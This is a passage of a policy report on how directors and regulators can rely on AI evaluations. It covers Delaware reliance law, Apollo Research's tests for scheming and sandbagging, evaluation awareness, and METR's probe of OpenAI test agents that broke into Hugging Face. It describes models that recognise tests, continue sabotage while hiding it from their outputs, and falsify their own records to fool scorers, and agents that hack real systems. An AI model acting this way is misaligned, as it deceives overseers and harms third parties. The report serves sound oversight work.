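In 1995 Disney's board approved a contract for its new president, Michael Ovitz, with advice from a pay expert, Graef Crystal. Ovitz left after 14 months with a $130 million severance package (JURIST, *Delaware high court upholds Disney severance ruling*, 2006). Crystal later admitted that nobody had worked out the total cost beforehand and said he wished they had.

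Shareholders sued. In 2000 the Delaware Supreme Court, in *Brehm v. Eisner*, accepted that the cost was important and that the board could have calculated it. But the court presumed that the directors had properly relied on Crystal, and Crystal's later regret did not rebut this. The shareholders needed to allege specific facts that would show, for example, that:

- the directors did not actually rely on the expert
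- they did not rely in good faith
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence
- nobody took reasonable care in choosing the expert, and the directors were to blame
- the directors overlooked something important and available that was so obvious that they were grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised
- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud

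Directors do not lose their protection just because the expert was wrong. They would keep it, for example, if the only evidence against them were an evaluator's admission after a model's release that it should have run another test. The fifth item is the closest to a check on the advice itself, but it covers only glaring omissions.

The shareholders had a chance to file a better complaint, and the directors won the 37-day trial that followed. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that result in 2006. In *Brehm*, the court had distinguished directors' legal duties from good corporate governance, which it called highly desirable but not legally required.

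### The duty to monitor critical risks

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on the information they receive, but directors also have a duty to ensure that information about serious risks reaches them. In early 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak caused by ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed in *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019).

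The complaint alleged that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no procedure that required managers to report on it. Managers had passed on some favourable information but not important reports that gave a much worse picture. A lower court had dismissed the claim, partly because outside parties were monitoring the plants for contamination and managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level monitoring system. An article on JD Supra explains that managers decided whether their reports on operations would cover food safety. The court would not accept this for a risk it called "essential and mission critical", a phrase quoted in *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on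 Corporate Governance, 2022).

The court ruled before any trial, so it was judging the allegations and did not find that the directors had broken their duty. It also noted that such claims usually fail because the board can point to a relevant committee, regular reports or its use of outside monitors and consultants (quoted in McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020). An outside evaluation that reaches the board therefore helps show that the directors were overseeing the risk, even if the evaluation is poor evidence about the model.

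A Delaware court applied the same duty to Boeing's directors in August 2026. The board had created a safety committee after two fatal crashes, and managers briefed the board on safety at every meeting. A panel still blew out of an airliner in January 2024. The court dismissed the shareholders' claims, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm. It held that this kind of liability requires directors to have known they were failing in their duty, so even gross negligence is not enough. An ignored warning also has to be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows.

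### What directors have to read for themselves

The Federal Court of Australia set a firmer limit on reliance in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). The 2007 accounts of Centro, a property group, listed short-term debt as long-term, about A$1.5 billion in one part of the group and A$500 million in another. They also omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion for an associated company's short-term debts. The directors had relied on management and the auditors when they approved the accounts.

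The judge described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and accepted that they had no reason to distrust the people they relied on. But Australian law made each director responsible for approving the accounts, and the judge held that directors could not delegate reading the accounts and thinking about them. An experienced auditor, appearing as an expert witness for the directors, said it would be "rare indeed" for non-executive directors to notice such a mistake. The judge replied that the directors didn't need to master accounting standards. They knew about the debts, or should have known, and only had to read the accounts with that knowledge in mind.

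This decision does not bind Delaware courts, and the Australian test of reasonable care is stricter than gross negligence. It still suggests that directors without technical training can check whether an evaluation matches the plans they have approved. Suppose an evaluator tested a model without internet access, and the directors recently approved a plan to sell it with internet access. They can notice the mismatch even if they could not have designed or run the tests.

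### A protected board can be wrong

The audit rules and section 141(e) both deal with reliance on experts, but an auditor has to do more to justify it.

| Question | Auditor using its own specialist under ISA 620 | Delaware director using an outside expert |
|---|---|---|
| Is the expert competent? | Evaluate this | Reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence |
| Is the expert objective? | Evaluate this | No separate test |
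| Are the source data and methods sound? | Evaluate them if they are significant | No separate test, but do not rely blindly |
| Who answers for a mistaken conclusion? | The auditor remains responsible for the opinion | The director is protected if the conditions hold |

The rules differ because auditors check accounts for the benefit of people who will rely on them, while Delaware law gives directors room to take business risks without fear that a judge will second-guess them years later. In a case about reliance, the judge decides whether the directors behaved properly and need not decide whether the expert was right.

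Two boards could each receive a clean report on a model that had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the evaluation. One board's evaluator detects 90% of dangerous models and the other's detects 50%, but neither board has any reason to suspect a difference. Under the assumptions of the earlier invented example, the chance that the model is dangerous after a clean report is 2.6% for the first board and 11.6% for the second. Both boards have the same legal protection if they chose their evaluators carefully and relied on them in good faith.

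A regulator therefore should not treat a board's approval as a second opinion on the model, because the directors may have added nothing to the evaluator's evidence even if they behaved properly.

### A clean evaluation and a warning from staff

Suppose an outside evaluator finds no sign that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The board also receives a memo from four of the company's security engineers. They write that the evaluator stopped each test after two hours, and that the model broke into a practice network when they left it running overnight. The chief executive wants to release the model the following week.

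Suppose the clean report had cut the chance of danger from 20% to 2.6%, and the engineers are ten times as likely to write such a memo about a dangerous model as about a safe one. If their mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's, the memo raises the chance of danger to about 21%, which leaves the board about as uncertain as it was before the evaluation.

Delaware law does not require the directors to side with the engineers. If they investigate the memo and decide in good faith that the model is safe enough, they will probably be protected even if the engineers turn out to be right. Several facts would affect how strong this protection is:

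| Fact | Stronger protection | Weaker protection |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | A board committee compared several firms with experience in computer security | The directors knew that the chief executive had replaced a firm that refused to give a clean report |
| What the directors read | The full report and the memo | One slide with the overall conclusion |
| What they asked | They put the overnight test to the evaluator and got a written answer | Nobody mentioned the memo at the meeting |
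| What the evaluator tested | The version and tools that customers will get | A version without those tools, as the first page of the report makes clear |
| Plans after release | Managers must report attempted attacks to the board every month | The board has asked for no further reports on safety |

A standard charter clause would shield directors from damages if they were merely careless about the memo, but not if they understood that it described a serious danger and deliberately ignored it, since that could be bad faith. After the Boeing ruling, a warning about cyberattacks would probably not support a claim if the model instead helped someone make a poison, because that is a different type of harm.

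If the memo never reached the board, the directors could argue that they had considered all the information reasonably available to them. That argument would be weaker if the head of security was in the room and nobody asked whether the staff agreed with the report, since Trans Union's directors made the same mistake with Romans. If the company had no way for such warnings to reach the board, shareholders could bring a claim like the one in the Blue Bell case. The Boeing court refused to treat detailed safety reporting as evidence of disloyalty, so directors have less reason to avoid bad news for fear of being accused of ignoring it.

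To make its decision, the board needs to know whether the overnight result is real. It could delay the release and ask the evaluator to repeat a few tests without the two-hour limit. This would strengthen the directors' legal position, but the main benefit would be better evidence about the model.

### The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Section 141(e) covers directors and members of board committees, which under section 141(c) consist of directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is such a committee, but it belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. OpenAI kept it there, with the power to halt a model's release, when it restructured in October 2025. Section 141 also applies to the governing bodies of corporations without shares, such as the Foundation, so the committee's members can claim protection when they rely on an evaluator. The company's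 own directors have a less certain claim if they rely on the committee, because the section refers to committees of the board and this one reports to a different board.

Anthropic's directors have the ordinary protection of section 141(e), but the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust do not, because they are trustees rather than directors. Any similar protection for them would have to come from trust law or the Trust's own terms. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. A trustee who reads a worrying evaluation therefore influences the response mainly by helping to choose the directors, who decide what to do about the model.

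OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty gives them firmer legal ground to delay a profitable model because of a safety warning, but it does not change the conditions for relying on an expert. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed and have no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public cannot use it to challenge how a board used an evaluation.

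## Apollo Research: testing models that may recognise a test

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive people, sabotage their work or try to escape human control. Models increasingly recognise such tests, so good behaviour in one may not show how a model would behave elsewhere. In February 2026 Apollo declined to assess one of Anthropic's models for this reason.

### What Apollo tests for

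Apollo has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to its *Scheming research*, which lists its findings up to July 2026. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Such a model might mislead its users, disable a monitoring system or copy itself to another computer. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability.

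Many of the tests put a model in a simulated job with a goal, some tools and a reason to break the rules. GPT-5, for example, gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations and used tools it had promised not to use, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Apollo runs its tests repeatedly and counts how often the model acts covertly, which means strategically misrepresenting, omitting or concealing information that users or developers would consider important.

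OpenAI included Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 in the model's system card, the document where a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive in the other tests of covert action.

Apollo tests for sandbagging by asking a model questions with and without an incentive to do badly and comparing the scores. GPT-5.5 showed no sign of sandbagging in one test, where it answered 99.6% of questions correctly despite an incentive to score below 50%. Apollo also measures how well a model can carry out sabotage, and GPT-5.5 outperformed people on every hard sabotage task for which Apollo had human results.

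Apollo reported finding no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with. An overseer can treat this as evidence that GPT-5.5 is safe only if they have some other reason to think the earlier models were safe.

### Why recognising a test weakens a clean result

GPT-5.5 passed the sandbagging test with 99.6%, but it often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Apollo found clear signs of this in 52% of the samples that included an incentive to do badly and in none of the others. Sometimes the model named the kind of test. It may have answered correctly because it never sandbags, or because it suspected that Apollo was checking. Apollo said that this made the result harder to interpret.

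In this report's first invented example, an evaluator detected 90% of dangerous models, and a clean report reduced the chance of danger from 20% to 2.6%. Suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well throughout. The evaluator now detects only 45% of them, and the chance of danger after a clean report is 12.6%. If the same models also recognise the tests of a second, equally good evaluator, clean reports from both only lower the chance to 12.3%.

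An experiment on OpenAI's o3 suggests that the model acts covertly more often when it is not thinking about being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning to remove passages in which it speculated about being tested, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

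### Black-box and white-box access

Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets them examine or alter what happens inside the model. Many evaluators have a level of access in between, such as permission to read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can reveal about evaluation awareness |
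|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Whether an answer mentions a test |
| Black-box plus chain of thought | Also read the model's reasoning | Whether the model writes that it suspects a test |
| White-box | Also read and alter the model's internal activity | Whether the model represents the situation as a test without writing so, and how it behaves when that signal is weaker |

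A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so reading its chain of thought is not enough. When Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of this unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a simulated conversation in which a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. But when a tool translated the model's internal activity into words, the output described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

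Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of similar prompts, where only one prompt in each pair described an agent realising that it was in a test. The difference between the recordings gave them a pattern associated with test awareness, which they weakened while the model was running. They also tried unrelated patterns to check whether any interference would change the model's behaviour.

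Weakening the awareness pattern increased misbehaviour moderately, mainly by making Mythos Preview more willing to help people misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the pattern weakened, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than an unmodified Claude Opus 4.6.

White-box access can therefore strengthen confidence in a clean result as well as weaken it. This experiment gives some reason to believe that test awareness was not hiding much deception in Mythos Preview, at least in the situations Anthropic tried. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself, on an early version of its own model. For an overseer, the result is source data from the company under evaluation, and an outsider with only black-box access could not check it.

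### Claude Opus 4.6: no evidence either way

Anthropic gave Apollo two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, one on 24 January 2026 and the other on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first version. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but it reported "high levels" of the model writing that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo did not give a figure.

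Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought that it would learn little more without substantial further experiments, and that these would take significant time to develop. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Apollo stated that nobody should treat these tests as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment.

An overseer who accepts Apollo's account should keep the same estimate of the chance of danger as before the tests. Someone who skimmed the summary could easily mistake "no egregious misbehaviour" for a favourable result. In the terms of the audit rules, Apollo had the competence to assess the model but lacked the capability, because the available time and experiments did not suit a model that so often recognised the tests.

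The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and did report results. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. It also measured evaluation awareness in several ways:

| What the institute measured | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentioned being evaluated, without a prompt to consider it | 2.3% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
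| Model correctly picked the evaluation from a pair of conversations | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Model recognised a single conversation as an evaluation | 45.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluations less often than the older models but was better at recognising them when asked. An overseer who saw only the first row might conclude that evaluation awareness had become less of a problem. The low figure also contrasts with the high levels Apollo observed in the same model, which suggests the rate depends heavily on the test.

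The institute warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage. It added that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. Rare sabotage would be a problem even if the model never recognised a test. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, an evaluator who runs 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing no sabotage.

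### Claude Mythos Preview

Apollo's list of its work does not include Mythos Preview, and Anthropic does not name the outside organisation that tested the model for sabotage of safety research. It was probably the UK's AI Security Institute, because the institute later published very similar findings. Anthropic's account does not include the length of the test. The tester examined two unreleased versions and could read the full chain of thought.

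Neither version sabotaged research when the tester simply gave it work to do. Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of these tasks, compared with none for Opus 4.6. When the tester asked Mythos Preview to tell evaluations from real use, it was right 78% of the time. The tester concluded that the finding of no sabotage "should therefore be interpreted cautiously".

A second test did find sabotage. The tester gave the model records of work in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage research, and asked it to continue. The earlier version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases in which Mythos Preview continued, its output to users did not match its reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who saw only the outputs could have missed this. The tester did not claim that the model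 would start such sabotage itself, and said it was unclear whether the model would ever encounter such a situation in real use.

### Qualifications in later reports

Apollo tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release in July 2026 and again found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk than earlier models. The model's accuracy did not fall when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. But OpenAI reported that in one sandbagging test, the model completely misjudged the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. The result is still hard to interpret, because a model that guesses wrongly may still change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants.

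The rates are hard to compare between reports. Forkast reported that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But the GPT-5.5 system card gives 22.1% for GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different versions of the model or different sets of tests. An overseer should not treat a lower rate in a newer system card as progress unless the evaluator ran the same tests on both models.

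Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* disclosed that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet observed. Meta released the model anyway. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also described the model's rate of evaluation awareness as significant and said that the model did not always put this awareness into words.

Events outside the alignment tests can also change a developer's assessment. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. METR, which tested the model externally, reported findings "consistent" with a different part of Anthropic's assessment, on automated AI research. A reader who saw only the word "consistent" could wrongly take METR's findings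 as support for the alignment conclusion as well.

### The argument over deeper access

In May 2026 Apollo argued that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It made the case with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI. They asked developers to give evaluators:

- the raw chain of thought, because a summary could leave out a model's remarks about being tested
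- versions of the model with fewer safeguards, since safety training may suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it
- the ability to train the model further, known as fine-tuning
- the model's internal activity, which may show awareness that the model does not express
- controls for weakening that awareness, if the developer uses them in its own tests

Apollo's general principle is that outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers. It would allow exceptions if the developer can show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. This rule would help an overseer, who could ask the developer which methods its own staff used and then check whether the outside evaluators could use them too.

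Apollo's claim that awareness affects every black-box result goes further than its evidence. The o3 experiment covered one model, and the effects in Mythos Preview were mostly modest. White-box tools can also be wrong. In one case, an Anthropic tool found signs that Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader, while another did not. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since deeper access would make its work easier and more valuable. But these objections do not make a clean black-box result reliable, because an evaluator who cannot measure the effect of awareness does not know whether it is small.

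Developers have reasons to limit access. A rival could use a model's raw reasoning to train its own, and criminals could misuse a stolen copy with fewer safeguards. OpenAI left some details of its GPT-5.6 safeguards out of the public system card because they could help attackers.

The evaluators' own security is also a concern. During a cyber test in 2026, AI agents at the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute has since tightened its security and says it has more work to do.

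Apollo accepts that deeper access needs special infrastructure and suggests isolated facilities for the most sensitive tests, but leaves the technical details to further research. Developers have already found some partial solutions. OpenAI let the UK institute read its exact safety policies and the reasoning of the system that monitors GPT-5.6, an arrangement it called "grey box" access. Anthropic promised to show some outside reviewers the passages it had redacted from its risk report on Mythos Preview, and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. An overseer could then ask someone other than the developer whether the secrecy is justified. OpenAI has since given Apollo a place inside the company as an embedded assessor.

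### What it takes to show that a model can do something

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. Evaluation awareness does little to weaken this result. The institute had reviewed the network's security design and had not planted a way in, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to break into a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported.

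GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack with the public version of the model. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company.

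Within those conditions, however, the finding is strong. If each attempt had the same chance of success, 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance was at least 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra may have known it was being tested, but it could not have broken into the network without the ability to do so. The result would be just as convincing if the institute had lacked white-box access or been short of time, because more access or time might have revealed further abilities but would not have disproved this one.

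A failure to find an ability depends much more on the evaluator. GPT-5.5 broke into the easier network in one of ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success fails five times in a row 59% of the time, so an evaluator who stopped after five attempts would probably have missed this ability. The institute also limited how much text GPT-5.5 could process in each attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore evidence about what it can do with the attempts and computing power it was given, and it might succeed with more.

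The same difference appeared when the institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6. In every round it found universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards for many different requests, and it often needed only hours to develop them. Each jailbreak proved that the safeguards had a weakness. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. An overseer who heard only that OpenAI had dealt with every reported jailbreak could wrongly conclude that none remained.

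Positive findings still need checking. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so an apparent success may only mean that a model found a shortcut in the test. Because of the setup error in Zero Energy, an overseer also has reason to ask how much the extra access helped. The overseer can ask the evaluator to use the record of a successful attempt to show that each important step was genuine.

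Findings about what a model tends to do are also weaker than findings about what it can do. If a model lies in an artificial scenario, that shows it can lie, but it may not lie in ordinary work. The test in which Mythos Preview continued another agent's sabotage had this limitation. A model that recognises a test might also misbehave because that seems to be what the evaluator wants, so awareness of the test can distort bad results as well as good ones.

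How much proof an overseer needs depends on the decision. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This was reasonable even though the safeguards were off, because defenders must prepare for attackers who get past the safeguards or obtain a similar model without them. A regulator deciding whether to allow the public version would also need tests with the safeguards on.

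If those tests found no successful attacks, the regulator should ask how many attempts the evaluator made, what computing power and access it had, and whether the success rate was still rising when it stopped. For a clean result on deception, it should also ask how often the model recognised the tests, how the evaluator measured this, and whether anyone checked how the model behaved when that awareness was reduced. If the evaluator cannot answer, the regulator can ask for more testing or give the clean result little weight in its decision.

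## METR's investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Each agent was a running copy of a model that used software tools to work through a task. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI detected activity that led it to trace the break-in to its own agents.

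METR could study records of what these agents had already done, whereas Apollo's tests can only suggest what a model might do later. But OpenAI supplied those records and also had a say in the questions, the dates and the published text.

### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and was under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

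The investigators could read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either.

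METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let the investigators publish 30 of them, and they paraphrased some of the others. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. They stand by their conclusions,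 but acknowledge in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access next time. The audit rules would class METR's need for future access as a self-interest threat. But the report includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company did not use its power to remove everything unwelcome. Because of the footnote, an overseer has more reason to discount the report's tone than its numbers.

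### What the findings rest on

The report's findings differ widely in how much checking they received.

| Subject | Evidence | How far an overseer can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board | A text search, checked against a random sample of messages | As a close estimate |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model's reading of every transcript | As evidence that hundreds took part |
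| The main motive was to learn how the test was scored | An AI model's labels for 100 agents, without careful checking | As a plausible explanation |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | An AI model's search for examples | As weak evidence, since the search could have missed some |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate | None, because it was outside the scope | Not at all |

### Counting the agents

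The figure of 1,200 closely matches the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI found by searching its records for the message board's name. A text search takes little judgement, and anyone with the records could repeat it. The greater danger was that OpenAI might not have supplied all the relevant transcripts.

During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied the fuller set.

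On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and matched six more to an agent in the new set, leaving one unexplained. With a random sample, one miss in 100 implies, with 95% confidence, that agents in the set wrote at least 95% of the messages.

Both sets of records still came from OpenAI, and in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators saw no sign of larger alterations, but a successful one might leave no trace. Before OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, agents had also gained high-level access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages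 in any important way, but could not rule it out.

The figure of 700 depends more on judgement. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly intended to help, such as searching the internet for exposed passwords. They did not estimate how often it was wrong, but even fairly large errors would leave hundreds of agents in the attack. If it missed 10% of the agents that took part and wrongly flagged 5% of the other agents on the board, the true number would be about 750. If it missed none but wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the true number would be about 575.

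News coverage made the number sound more exact. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents "directly attacked" the company, not one or two as previously believed, but the classifier's definition also covered indirect help. The earlier figure may have come from confusing models with agents, since OpenAI had attributed the attack to two models, and a single model can run as thousands of agents.

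Neither count measures how common this behaviour was. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a minority. However, OpenAI redacted some of the figures about these runs, and a regulator that wanted to know what share of the agents joined in would have to ask it for the total.

### Inferring the motive

An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to break into by the intended method. Agents given impossible tasks worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so by the investigators' account the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers. Instead, they looked for a way to deceive the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face.

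Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. Their evidence is an AI analysis of the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

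The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent looking for another agent's transcript might want to copy a solution or see how the scorer had judged it. The overlap between 97 and 89 is therefore more informative than the split between 60 and 30, which could change with different category definitions.

Agents that joined at the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from those that started the search. The agent that first asked the others for Hugging Face passwords was interested in a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. And the labels depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out things that affected their behaviour, as Anthropic found with evaluation awareness.

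OpenAI could have rerun the same model with an accurate description of how the scorer worked, to see whether it still tried to break into other companies' systems. The investigators could not try this because the model was locked away. They also could not test their answer to the one question OpenAI had added, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. They answered that impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. This is a reasonable reading of the transcripts, but nobody compared the agents with others given only solvable tasks.

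The uncertainty matters to a safety manager choosing a remedy. If the impossible tasks were the main cause, removing them might prevent a repeat. But if the model would break rules to finish any difficult task, it could do so again in ordinary work, and the manager would have to change its training or limit its access.

### AI agents as research assistants

The investigators relied heavily on AI because there was too much text for them to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person about 50 hours to read. Three people would have needed more than six years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length, and the investigators had six days.

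They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many of the messages and selected passages from the transcripts, and spot-checked the agents' conclusions. These checks uncovered serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records entirely. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

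The investigators tested the time estimates more rigorously. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the analysis agents estimated it from moments when the time appeared on an agent's screen. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these known times, one by one, and compared each with the estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates also agreed well with the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI supplied. An overseer can therefore rely on the general order of events, but should be more careful about the start and end of a transcript, where known times were scarce.

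The judgements about motive and deception have no comparable support. GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest on those subjects, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the plan.

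The investigators found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed. This weakens every finding that something was rare or absent. For example, a search found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, none of which did so. These cases show that some agents considered it, but the number could be low partly because GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked or explained away others.

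Commenters on LessWrong asked whether METR could have used another developer's model. A second model would be a useful check because it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases. An overseer could ask for both models to label the same 100 transcripts and for a person to read the passages where they disagree. To catch errors that both models make, the evaluator could also insert invented examples of deception and count how many each model finds. In the audit rules' terms, AI agents added to the investigators' capability by saving them time, but the investigators still had to evaluate the work.

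### OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's records

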